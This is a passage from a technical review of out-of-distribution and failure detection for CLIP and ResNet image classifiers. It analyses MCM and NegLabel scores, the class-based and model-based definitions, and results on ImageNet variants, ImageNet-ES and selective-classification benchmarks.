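MCM = max exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ)

where the sum runs over all known classes. This is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ controls how much the softmax exaggerates differences between the similarities.

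MCM needs no training images and no examples of unknown classes. Using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, it reached an average AUROC of 90.8% on standard ImageNet against four sets of unknown images. A Mahalanobis score computed from the same encoder's image features reached 73.1%.

### What MCM measures at its actual temperature

At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.03 between two classes' similarities makes one softmax probability e³, or about 20, times the other. The maximum softmax probability therefore depends heavily on the gap between the two highest similarities. If a sketched dog matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well, the score drops to about 0.5, even though both classes are known.

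Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1, however, and report similar performance anywhere from 0.5 to 100. At a temperature of 1, the similarities differ too little for the exponential to exaggerate them. The average of the exponentials is then almost the same as the exponential of the average, so with K known classes

MCM ≈ (1/K) × exp(best similarity − average similarity)

The score therefore follows the gap between the best similarity and the average one. With 1,000 classes, a best similarity of 0.30 and an average of 0.15 give a score of 0.00116. An image that matched every class equally would get 0.00100. The scores are very close together, but a detector uses only their order. Higher temperatures make little difference because they compress the scores further but still rank images by the same gap.

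Confusion between two classes hardly affects the gap between the best similarity and the average. Suppose the best similarity is 0.26 and the runner-up's rises from 0.16 to 0.26, creating a tie. The average over 1,000 classes rises by 0.0001, so MCM at a temperature of 1 falls by about 0.01%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change would roughly halve the score. Even if the similarity rose by 0.10 for each of 100 similar dog breeds, the gap would shrink by only 0.01.

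Other scores that Ming and colleagues tried on standard ImageNet support this reading. The difference between the two highest similarities gave an AUROC of only 70.2%. The highest similarity alone gave 83.6%, seven points below MCM, so taking the average into account helps considerably.

If a new style lowered an image's similarity to every class name by the same amount, the gaps between those similarities would stay the same, and so would the MCM score. The score falls when similarity to the best-matching name drops more than similarity to the other names.

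### How NegLabel chooses and uses its words

NegLabel, the detector introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compares an image with the known labels and with a large set of negative labels, which are words unrelated to the known classes. For example, a photograph of a capacitor matches none of the known class names well, but it should match the word "capacitor".

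They took the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates and encoded each word with CLIP's text encoder. For each candidate w, they calculated

d(w) = 5th percentile of {−cos(w, known label k)}

and kept the 10,000 words with the highest values. The minus sign turns similarity into distance. With 1,000 known labels, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest label. A word for an unusual dog breed is close to many known breeds, so the procedure tends to drop it. A synonym for lighthouse could survive, because being close to one or two known labels does not affect the percentile.

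Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, criticise the method for letting in such false negatives. They point out that cosine similarity isn't guaranteed to match similarity in meaning. But the exact percentile makes little difference on standard ImageNet, where any choice from the nearest label to the median gives an AUROC between 94.0% and 94.2%.

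The number of words matters more. With the 100 most distant words, NegLabel's AUROC is 53.2%, hardly better than chance, whereas 100 random words give 90.3%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the most distant words are far from unknown images as well as known ones. The AUROC peaks at 94.2% with 10,000 mined words, compared with 92.0% for 10,000 random words. It falls to 92.7% with 50,000 mined words, which include many closer to the known labels.

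The score is the share of the total softmax weight that goes to the known labels:

NegLabel = Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j/τ)]

The temperature is 0.01. Because the numerator sums over all the known labels, a tie between husky and malamute does not lower the score. Three hypothetical images show how using this sum differs from using the maximum.

| Image | Husky | Malamute | Best negative label | Maximum softmax, τ = 0.01 | NegLabel, τ = 0.01 | MCM × 1,000, τ = 1 |
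|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a husky | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Sketch of a husky | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Small husky in a snowy landscape | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.07 |

*The two columns at τ = 0.01 count only the labels shown; the maximum softmax leaves out the negative label. The last column assumes 1,000 known labels with an average similarity of 0.15.*

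The sketch gets a low maximum softmax probability at a temperature of 0.01 because of the tie. NegLabel gives it the same score as the clear photograph because both images match known labels much better than the negative label. MCM at its actual temperature also gives the sketch a lower score, but only because its best similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.26. NegLabel fails on the third image, where a negative label such as "snowfield" describes the picture better than the name of the small dog does.

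Jiang and colleagues give a real example of the first problem, a husky wearing a shark costume. CLIP labels the image a great white shark and also fails to distinguish clearly between husky and malamute. All three are known classes, so NegLabel still gives the image a high score.

To limit accidental matches, NegLabel divides the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, scores the image with each group and averages the results. Suppose the snowfield label is in one group, and the best negative label in each of the other 99 has a similarity of 0.20. Those 99 groups score 0.91 each, which raises the third image's score from 0.16 to 0.90. Grouping cannot help if many groups contain a word that fits the landscape. On standard ImageNet, grouping raised the AUROC from 93.8% to 94.2% and lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

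Jiang and colleagues also explain mathematically why many negative labels can work better than a few. Suppose a known image matches each negative label with probability p₁ and an unknown image with a higher probability p₂. With M independent labels, the number of matches has mean Mp and standard deviation √(Mp(1 − p)), where p is p₁ or p₂. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, 100 labels give about 1 ± 1 matches for a known image and 2 ± 1.4 for an unknown one, which overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the counts are 100 ± 10 and 200 ± 14, which hardly overlap.

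Real words are not independent, because an image that matches "snowfield" will probably match "tundra" too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that extra words eventually overlap in meaning with earlier ones. They note that adding words makes detection worse if known images match the negative labels more often than unknown images do. A covariate shift could cause this by making known objects harder to recognise or by placing them in prominent surroundings.

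### Results on the four variants

Jiang and colleagues tested both detectors with CLIP ViT-B/16, using standard ImageNet and then each variant as the known images. The unknown images were always photographs from four sets: iNaturalist (plants), Places (scenes), Textures and SUN (scenes and natural objects).

| Known images | MCM: AUROC | NegLabel: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | NegLabel: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
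| Standard ImageNet | 90.82 | 94.21 | 43.93 | 25.40 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.43 | 93.08 | 55.61 | 29.77 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.26 | 93.59 | 70.13 | 27.42 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68 | 94.54 | 76.72 | 20.63 |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16 | 87.94 | 80.88 | 43.23 |

*Averages over the four unknown sets, in percent. FPR95 uses a threshold reset on each set of known images.*

MCM's AUROC is between 3 and 19 points lower on the variants than on standard ImageNet. NegLabel's AUROC falls by about one point on ImageNet-V2 and by less on ImageNet-Sketch, and rises slightly on ImageNet-R. It drops substantially only on ImageNet-A. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet-R images, MCM wrongly accepts about three quarters of the unknown images and NegLabel about one fifth.

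The MCM result for sketches is close to the one in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which reports an AUROC of 82.36% and an FPR95 of 70.13%. Peng and colleagues' table has the same figures as Jiang and colleagues' for both detectors on all four variants, so it is not a separate confirmation.

| Known images | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
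|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 94.6 / 99.5 | 92.3 / 95.5 | 90.3 / 91.6 | 86.1 / 90.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 91.8 / 99.4 | 89.9 / 94.5 | 86.5 / 90.0 | 81.5 / 88.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 87.7 / 99.3 | 85.4 / 94.9 | 81.2 / 90.8 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.2 / 99.6 | 80.3 / 96.0 | 75.5 / 92.0 | 67.7 / 90.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.5 / 98.8 | 76.2 / 89.8 | 71.0 / 82.9 | 62.0 / 80.3 |

*AUROC of MCM / NegLabel, in percent, for each set of unknown images.*

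NegLabel detects iNaturalist images almost perfectly on every variant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ImageNet's classes, many of which are animals or foods, and iNaturalist's plants. Plant words therefore make excellent negative labels. A simpler score that ignores the known labels and only counts how many negative labels an image matches reaches 99.0% against iNaturalist on standard ImageNet. It reaches only 62.0% against Places, perhaps because scenes contain many things, some of which also appear in photographs of known objects.

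The averages therefore make NegLabel look slightly better than it is. On ImageNet-A, its FPR95 is 4.1% for iNaturalist but 44.4% for SUN, 60.1% for Places and 64.3% for Textures. MCM is worse on all four, with an FPR95 between 76.9% and 86.4%. None of the four OOD sets was chosen for being close to the known classes, so the experiment does not test NegLabel on near-OOD images under the same shifts. The unknown images are also all photographs, which may make renditions easier to separate from them.

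NegLabel's advantage under shift also appears with a much larger model. *ClusterMine* (2025) compares NegLabel with MCM using a ViT-H version of CLIP, six unknown sets and 40,000 negative labels. MCM is marginally better on standard ImageNet, with an AUROC of 92.5% compared with 92.3%. NegLabel leads by 1.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 12.2 points on ImageNet-A (84.4% compared with 72.2%).

### Did the detectors use 200 labels or 1,000?

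A detector tested on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A could use only the names of that set's 200 classes or all 1,000 ImageNet names. Jiang and colleagues do not specify which they used. According to the instructions for their code, the program selects negative labels from whichever known labels it receives, so it could run with either list.

A shorter list of known labels usually makes detection easier, because an unknown image has fewer chances to resemble one of them. Using only 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes raises MCM's AUROC from 90.8% to 94.5% and NegLabel's from 94.2% to 97.5%. If the ImageNet-R test used 200 labels, the shorter list could explain NegLabel's slight improvement there, and MCM's losses would understate the effect of the renditions. With 200 labels, NegLabel could also use the names of some other ImageNet classes as negative labels.

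The published results contain indirect evidence on this point. They also allow a rough estimate of how many shifted images a fixed threshold would accept, because the unknown images are the same in every test. MCM's threshold for standard ImageNet accepts 38.8% of SUN. If SUN's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that threshold lies at 0.28. Suppose the sketches' scores are also normal on this scale, with mean m and standard deviation s. Their AUROC of 85.35% and FPR95 of 67.24% then give two equations:

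m/√(1 + s²) = 1.05 and m − 1.645s = −0.45

The solution is m = 1.76 and s = 1.34. The share of sketches above the fixed threshold is therefore Φ((1.76 − 0.28)/1.34), or about 86%. Repeating the calculation with iNaturalist, Places or Textures also gives 86%, which suggests that the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation here.

The calculation works only if the unknown images have the same scores in both tests, which requires the same list of labels. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A tests probably used all 1,000 labels, because for MCM the estimates from the four unknown sets agree to within half a percentage point on each variant. If the tests had used only 200, the scores of plants, scenes and textures would probably have changed by different amounts, and the estimates would have conflicted.

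| Known images | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 92% | 93% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86% | 94% |
| ImageNet-R | 81% | 97% |
| ImageNet-A | 75% | 84–86% |

*Estimated share of known images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of standard ImageNet, assuming normally distributed scores and 1,000 labels. The NegLabel column leaves out iNaturalist, where the separation is too nearly complete for the calculation to give a single answer.*

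By this estimate, NegLabel could keep almost the same threshold when the images change from photographs to sketches or renditions, while MCM would reject 14% of the sketches and 19% of the renditions instead of the intended 5%. These estimates apply to this model and these scores. Averly and Chao's direct measurements with a CLIP ResNet-50 show more renditions accepted than sketches, the opposite of the order estimated for MCM.

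### Does lower classification accuracy explain MCM's losses?

Jiang and colleagues argue that MCM depends heavily on CLIP's ability to classify the known images, so its detection gets worse when a shift lowers accuracy. NegLabel treats the known labels as a whole, so confusion between them should affect its detection less. The accuracies Huang and colleagues measured for the same version of CLIP allow a simple test of this argument.

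| Known images | CLIP's accuracy | MCM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 66.7% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 72.2% |

The first three rows fit the explanation well, with AUROC falling about 0.4 points for each point of accuracy lost. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A do not fit. CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R than on standard ImageNet, yet MCM's AUROC is 14 points lower. CLIP is also slightly more accurate on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-Sketch, but MCM's AUROC is 10 points lower.

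The number of labels weakens this objection. The 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R comes from choosing among its 200 classes. If the detector used all 1,000 labels, its accuracy was lower, since 800 extra wrong answers can only turn correct predictions into mistakes. But to match the pattern of the first three rows, accuracy would have to fall to about 33%, well below CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch with all 1,000 labels. That seems unlikely, though only a measurement on ImageNet-R with all 1,000 labels could rule it out.

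MCM's formula gives a stronger reason to doubt the explanation. Jiang and colleagues probably used a temperature of 1, as Ming and colleagues did, because their average AUROC for MCM on standard ImageNet is within 0.1 points of Ming and colleagues' published figure. At that temperature, confusion between a husky and a malamute hardly changes the score. MCM can fall sharply without any extra classification errors if images match their best label less closely.

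Accuracy and detection can still fall together if the shift causes both. A sketch matches the word "husky" less well than a photograph does, which narrows the gap that MCM measures. The weaker match also makes another class more likely to score highest, so CLIP makes more mistakes. Whether a weaker match causes a mistake depends on the other labels. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so fewer of them are easily confused, and accuracy can stay high while the MCM score falls.

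In another comparison, which used only clean images, Ming and colleagues found that higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection. They trained a new last layer on top of CLIP ViT-B/16 to classify ImageNet, which raised accuracy from 67.0% to 79.4%. With maximum softmax probability as the detection score, this classifier reached an AUROC of 82.0%, almost nine points below MCM with the original model. With the energy score, it reached 92.3%, so detection depended on the score as well as the classifier.

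### Where NegLabel's advantage comes from

Summing over the known labels is only one difference between NegLabel and MCM. At NegLabel's low temperature, the sum keeps an image from scoring low just because CLIP cannot assign it to a single breed, as in the sketch example. But Jiang and colleagues found that the sum made little difference on standard ImageNet. Without grouping, replacing the sum in the numerator with its largest term lowered AUROC from 93.8% to 93.5% and slightly improved FPR95, from 28.2% to 27.5%. Ties between labels are probably more common for sketches and renditions, so the sum could matter more there, but they did not repeat the comparison on the variants.

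The prompts also differ, with MCM describing each class as a photo and NegLabel using phrases such as "The nice husky." When Jiang and colleagues gave NegLabel the prompt "A photo of a husky" instead, its AUROC on standard ImageNet fell from 94.2% to 91.3%, only half a point above MCM. Most of the loss came from Textures, where the AUROC fell from 90.2% to 80.8%. Much of NegLabel's lead on clean images may therefore come from the prompt. The prompt could also affect the results on sketches and renditions, which are not photos, but testing this would require running both detectors with the same prompts on the variants.

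Jiang and colleagues compared eight prompts on the four unknown sets from the main results and adopted the one with the highest AUROC. Some of NegLabel's lead may therefore reflect tuning to those sets. Such tuning is unlikely to explain its 18-point lead on ImageNet-R, which is much larger than any difference between the prompts on clean images.

The negative labels probably explain much of the rest. MCM uses only the known labels, so a known object that matches its label weakly can score much like an unknown one. NegLabel compares how well an image matches the known labels with how well it matches the negative labels. A sketch of a husky may match "husky" less well than a photograph does, but still better than it matches "snowfield" or "capacitor". An unknown plant will usually match some plant word among the negative labels better than any known label.

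This may also explain why NegLabel does well on ImageNet-R and badly on ImageNet-A. Many renditions, such as a toy or a tattoo, show one prominent object and little else, so few negative labels fit. ImageNet-A's photographs often have misleading backgrounds. When the known object is small or its surroundings are prominent, as with the husky in the snow, a negative label can describe the picture accurately and still make the detector reject it. Cropping ImageNet-A's photographs to the known object and rescoring them would test this explanation.

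## Should a misclassified image of a known class be accepted?

ImageNet-A lowered NegLabel's AUROC more than the other variants did, and CLIP mislabels about half of its photographs. Suppose one of them shows a dragonfly and the classifier labels it a fox. On the class-based view, the detector should accept the photograph, however odd it looks, because dragonfly is a known class. On the model-based view, the detector should reject it, because it is meant to stop wrong labels from reaching the user.

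Under both views, a detector should reject images of unknown classes and accept correctly classified images. The views differ only on misclassified images of known classes, which make up about 24% of standard ImageNet for a ResNet-50 but almost all of ImageNet-A.

### The model-based definition

*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* defines the model-based target for a classifier f and an image x with true class y:

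z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

An image of an unknown class always gets −1 because no known class label can be right. *TrustLoRA* (2025) uses the same target under the name "failure detection".

Averly and Chao argue that their definition settles the dispute over shifted images. Under it, a detector should reject every sketch if the classifier labels all photographs correctly and all sketches wrongly, and accept every sketch if the classifier never mislabels a known class. Real classifiers fall in between, so the detector should accept the sketches they label correctly and reject the rest. A defender of the class-based view can reply that it makes no assumption about accuracy, because an image of a known class should be accepted even if the classifier mislabels it.

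### A perfect failure detector with an AUROC of 75%

Suppose a classifier labels half of ImageNet-A correctly. Its detector scores every correctly labelled image above every OOD image, but the mislabelled images have the same spread of scores as the OOD images. A random ID image is correctly labelled half the time, and then it always wins the comparison with an OOD image. Otherwise it wins half the time. The class-based AUROC is therefore

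0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

The FPR95 looks even worse, at 90%. To accept 95 of every 100 known images, the threshold must accept all 50 correctly classified ones and 45 of the 50 misclassified ones. A threshold that accepts 90% of the misclassified images also accepts 90% of the OOD images. Yet a higher threshold would accept every correctly classified image and reject the rest, which is the goal of failure detection.

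If the classifier's accuracy is a, the AUROC of such a detector is (1 + a)/2. This is 74% for CLIP ViT-B/16, which labels 47.9% of ImageNet-A correctly. MCM's AUROC of 72% on ImageNet-A could therefore come from a good failure detector or from one that confuses many correctly labelled images with unknown ones.

NegLabel's AUROC of 88% is too high for a detector of this kind. Even if it ranked every correctly labelled image above all OOD images, its AUROC on the mislabelled ones would have to be at least (87.9 − 47.9)/52.1, or 77%. Ranking mislabelled images above OOD images is a success under the class-based view but not in failure detection. With such a ranking, a threshold that rejects most OOD images may still accept many of CLIP's mistakes.

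A detector that ranks all known images above all OOD images, but does not separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones, has a class-based AUROC of 100%. Its failure-detection AUROC depends on the mix of test images. It is 83% with 100 images from ImageNet-A and 100 OOD images, but 58% with the same 100 ImageNet-A images and 10 OOD images. Failure-detection results from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable.

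### Which scores win on which shift

Averly and Chao tested their six classifiers and five scores on the four variants and on eight sets of unknown classes, including scenes, textures, plants and animals, and house numbers. They left out ReAct because it can change the classifier's labels, which would also change the target.

They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified standard ImageNet photographs, and calculated the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), on each variant. Precision P is the share of accepted images that are correctly classified, and recall R is the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. Accepting every image gives R = 1 and P = a, the classifier's accuracy on that variant, so F1 is 2a/(1 + a). The last row of the table shows this baseline.

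| Score (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Misclassified standard images accepted | Unknown classes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.9 | 63.7 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 59.4 | 49.5 |
| Maximum logit | 88.3 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 63.9 | 47.6 |
| Energy | 87.0 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 25.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 14.3 | 76.3 | 42.9 |
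| GradNorm | 84.6 | 46.9 | 61.3 | 34.7 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| Accept everything | 87.3 | 45.4 | 61.1 | 34.4 | 100 | 100 |

*The four variant columns give F1 scores in percent (higher is better). The last two columns give acceptance rates in percent (lower is better), with unknown classes averaged over the eight sets.*

ViM is the best score for rejecting unknown classes with this classifier but the worst on ImageNet-A. It accepts 10% of the correctly labelled images there and 9% of the mislabelled ones, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The maximum softmax probability is best on three of the variants and on misclassified standard images, while the maximum logit is slightly ahead on ImageNet-Sketch.

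The best score for detecting unknown classes depends on the classifier. GradNorm and the maximum logit tie for first with a ResNet-50, while the maximum softmax probability performs best with the CLIP ResNet-50.

Even the best score, the maximum softmax probability, does poorly on ImageNet-A. It accepts 61% of the images that ViT-B/16 classifies correctly and 40% of those it misclassifies. Because ViT-B/16 classifies only 21% of the set correctly, just 28% of the accepted images have correct predictions. The maximum logit, energy and ViM all have lower F1 scores than accepting every image.

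Averly and Chao also found that F1 rises with accuracy on the shifted images, and concluded that a more robust classifier makes its own mistakes easier to detect. But F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts everything, which weakens this conclusion. On ImageNet-R, the maximum softmax probability gives an F1 of 80.3% with the CLIP ResNet-50 and 69.8% with the ordinary one, while accepting everything would give 75.5% and 53.2%. The CLIP detector also accepts 62% of the images its classifier misclassifies, compared with 34% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

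The threshold results support the model-based view better. A detector that must accept 95% of correctly classified photographs, rather than 95% of all standard ones, can use a higher threshold. With a ResNet-50, this cuts the share of Places scenes that the maximum softmax probability accepts from 71.6% to 48.8%. GradNorm's share falls only from 48.7% to 44.8%, so the choice of which images the detector must accept affects how the scores compare.

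Whether CLIP's result on ImageNet-A is good depends on whether a detector should accept misclassified images of known classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of standard photographs, the maximum softmax probability detector with CLIP ViT-B/16 accepts 89.7% of ImageNet-A, which is close to the intended rate. But CLIP labels only 50.1% of the set correctly in this test, so even if the detector accepts every correctly labelled image, it must also accept at least 79% of the mislabelled ones.

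### Why ImageNet-A is tied to ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues filtered ImageNet-A with two ResNet-50s, so under the model-based target, a ResNet-50 should reject almost every ImageNet-A image, just as it should reject images of unknown classes. Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 classifies 0.0% of the images correctly, so all five scores have an F1 of zero and cannot be ranked on this test.

Other classifiers make fewer mistakes on the same photographs.

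| Classifier | Correct on ImageNet-A | Share to reject: model-based | Share to reject: class-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71% | 29% | 0% |

*The first two accuracies come from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, the last two from Averly and Chao.*

ImageNet-A is a more informative test of failure detection for CLIP than for a ResNet-50, because it contains many images that CLIP classifies correctly and many that it misclassifies. But it is not a fair sample of CLIP's mistakes. The dataset's filter removed photographs that a ResNet-50 labels correctly, including some that CLIP gets wrong, so a detector could do well on ImageNet-A and still miss many of CLIP's typical errors. The filter also favours CLIP in comparisons with a ResNet-50, because it removed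 photographs based on the ResNet-50's correct predictions, not CLIP's.

### The case for each view

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a strong argument for the model-based target. They consider safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, where a wrong label can do harm whether or not the object belongs to a known class. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for detecting errors, assuming that a network correctly classifies data like its training data. Because test sets are labelled, researchers can measure errors directly and do not need the substitute.

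They also point out that it is hard to say where the training distribution ends. In their example, a network classifies 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step marks an obvious boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, but each prediction is still either right or wrong.

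This second argument is an objection to treating covariate shift as OOD, but not to the class-based view. Guérin and colleagues grant that the problem is better defined for new classes. The class-based target is ambiguous only when the shift makes the object unrecognizable, as when an image is too bright for anyone to see the dog.

Their first argument is harder to rebut when the user acts on the label, but some users want to find new classes. Suppose a biologist uses a detector to find species missing from a classifier's list. The classifier mislabels half of her 1,000 photographs of known species, and she has another 50 of new species. A perfect failure detector flags the 500 mislabeled photographs along with the 50 of new species, so only 9% of the 550 show a new species. A perfect class-based detector flags only the 50 photographs of new species.

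The biologist also cannot tell from a single "reject" decision whether to add a new label, as a new species requires, or to add more training photographs of dragonflies, which would help with a misclassified dragonfly.

The class-based target also stays the same when the classifier changes, so a benchmark can use one set of labels to compare detectors across models. The model-based target changes with each classifier, which makes comparison harder but suits a deployed system, because a better classifier should need to reject fewer images.

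Detecting errors and detecting new classes also require different information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes uncertainty about which known label is correct from uncertainty about whether any of them is. If a photograph could show either of two known dog breeds, it is very uncertain which label is correct, but certain that one of the known labels is. The paper criticises detectors for new classes that rely on uncertainty about which label is correct, but that uncertainty is useful for predicting mistakes.

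A third target depends on how the model reached its answer. For a system that guides aircraft landings, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on. This monitor would reject a correct prediction made without those features, which failure detection would accept. It could also accept a wrong prediction based on the usual features. The paper calls its target "out-of-model-scope", the name that Guérin and colleagues use for any input the model gets wrong.

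### Camera and lighting changes: ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested detectors on known classes under real changes in lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again, with the ceiling lights on or off and different settings for light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the originals correctly, but only 50.2% of the new test images taken with manual settings and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure.

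Baek and colleagues report score distributions under both the class-based and model-based definitions, but they report detection performance on ImageNet-ES only under the model-based one. For the class-based comparison, they plotted the scores of clean images, unknown textures and ImageNet-ES images for three detectors. The ImageNet-ES scores spread across the whole range between the other two groups. They conclude that treating all ImageNet-ES images as ID, or all as OOD, leads to large detection errors.

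They then split ImageNet-ES into correctly and wrongly classified images and calculated F1 scores for five detectors with an EfficientNet-B0 classifier. The maximum softmax probability, ReAct and ODIN (a refinement of the maximum softmax probability) consistently beat ViM and ASH. On five sets of unknown classes, however, ViM did best. This matches the pattern for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, though the classifier and the kind of shift are different.

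Baek and colleagues infer that newer detectors have become better at semantic shift and perhaps worse at covariate shift. That inference depends on the model-based definition. They criticize ViM for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong, but all of these images show known classes, so accepting them is correct under the class-based definition. They do not report an AUROC for ImageNet-ES against unknown classes, which would measure how well ViM does under that definition.

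Some of the images also lost essential visual features, so even the class-based label is doubtful. In other cases the classifier did well on images so bright that people struggled to recognise the object, so a detector that follows human judgement would reject some correct labels.

### Selective classification under covariate shift

Selective classification lets a classifier abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises this trade-off, but it also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The normalised version, NAURC, corrects for this by rescaling AURC so that a perfect ordering of the images would give 0 and a random ordering would give 1.

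Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, to derive the best possible score for deciding which images to accept. This score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c(x) is the density of correctly classified images and p_w(x) is that of misclassified ones. Any score that ranks images in the same order is equally good. An image's true class matters only because it determines whether the classification is correct.

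They approximate the ratio with Δ-KNN, which compares an image's distance to correctly classified training images with its distance to misclassified ones. They also combine it with RLog, the difference between the two highest logits. They test these scores with a large CLIP model (ViT-H/14) on mixtures of standard ImageNet and each variant.

| Score | Standard ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
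|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| RLog | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

*NAURC, lower is better. Each variant is mixed with standard ImageNet.*

RLog makes less than half of MCM's excess error on most of these sets. But when Ming and colleagues used the gap between the two highest similarities to detect unknown classes, the gap's AUROC was more than 20 points below MCM's. The two studies used different CLIP models, but the ranking probably reverses because when an image matches husky and malamute equally well, MCM hardly changes while RLog falls close to zero. RLog is therefore better for detecting labels that may be wrong, although MCM is better for recognising that an image belongs to a known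 class.

A detector also does better on the mixtures if it gives shifted images lower scores, because the classifier mislabels more of them than of the clean images. Heng and Soh therefore described each class in their prompt as "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo", expecting CLIP to be less confident about sketches and corrupted images. This slightly improved their results, but in a full-spectrum test the lower scores would count against the detector.

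Their results with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet agree with Averly and Chao's. On the mixture with ImageNet-Sketch, the NAURC is 0.20 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.33 for energy. For the Mahalanobis score it is 1.19, which is worse than a random ordering.

Recent gains over strong baselines are often small. On ImageNet-Sketch, *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a 1.15-point increase in AUROC and a 0.71-point decrease in FPR95.

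Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined why feature-based detectors designed for new classes do worse than the maximum softmax probability at predicting mistakes. They found that most of what these detectors measure is how well the features separate the known classes, which the softmax probability already reflects. Their own method, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features. In what remains, it measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the *predicted* class. It then combines two percentiles:

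S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Here s_m is the rank of the image's maximum softmax probability among those of correctly classified validation images, and s_r is the rank of its distance among theirs, with higher values for shorter distances. The weight w comes only from clean validation images.

CANARY matched or improved on the maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests, each pairing one of five classifiers with a shift. The metric was a version of AURC that subtracts the best achievable value. The largest gains came on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects.

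On ImageNet-A, Shin and Kim's added score helped more when it measured an image's distance to training images of its predicted class than to those of all classes. With ViT-B/16, the all-class version made failure prediction worse. An unusual dragonfly can be far from most training images and still be labeled correctly. If the classifier labels it a fox, its distance from the training images of foxes is better evidence of the mistake.

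## Better negative labels and detectors that learn during testing

Several newer detectors return to the class-based target and build on NegLabel, which compares an image with the known labels and with 10,000 words mined from WordNet. Debiased negative mining changes the choice of words and the formula. AdaNeg and online prototype learning also use the unlabelled test images to learn what known and unknown images look like. These two detectors do better on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than on standard ImageNet.

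### Negative labels that describe known classes

NegLabel's word list can contain false negatives, words that describe a known class and therefore match images of it. Ansari's *NegRefine* identifies two kinds, proper nouns and subcategories of known labels. If "acoustic guitar" is a known label, a guitar maker's brand name and "flamenco guitar" would both be false negatives.

Peng and colleagues treat the word corpus as a mixture of words related to a known label (P⁺) and true negatives, which are related to none of them (P⁻). With τ as the share of related words, the mixture is

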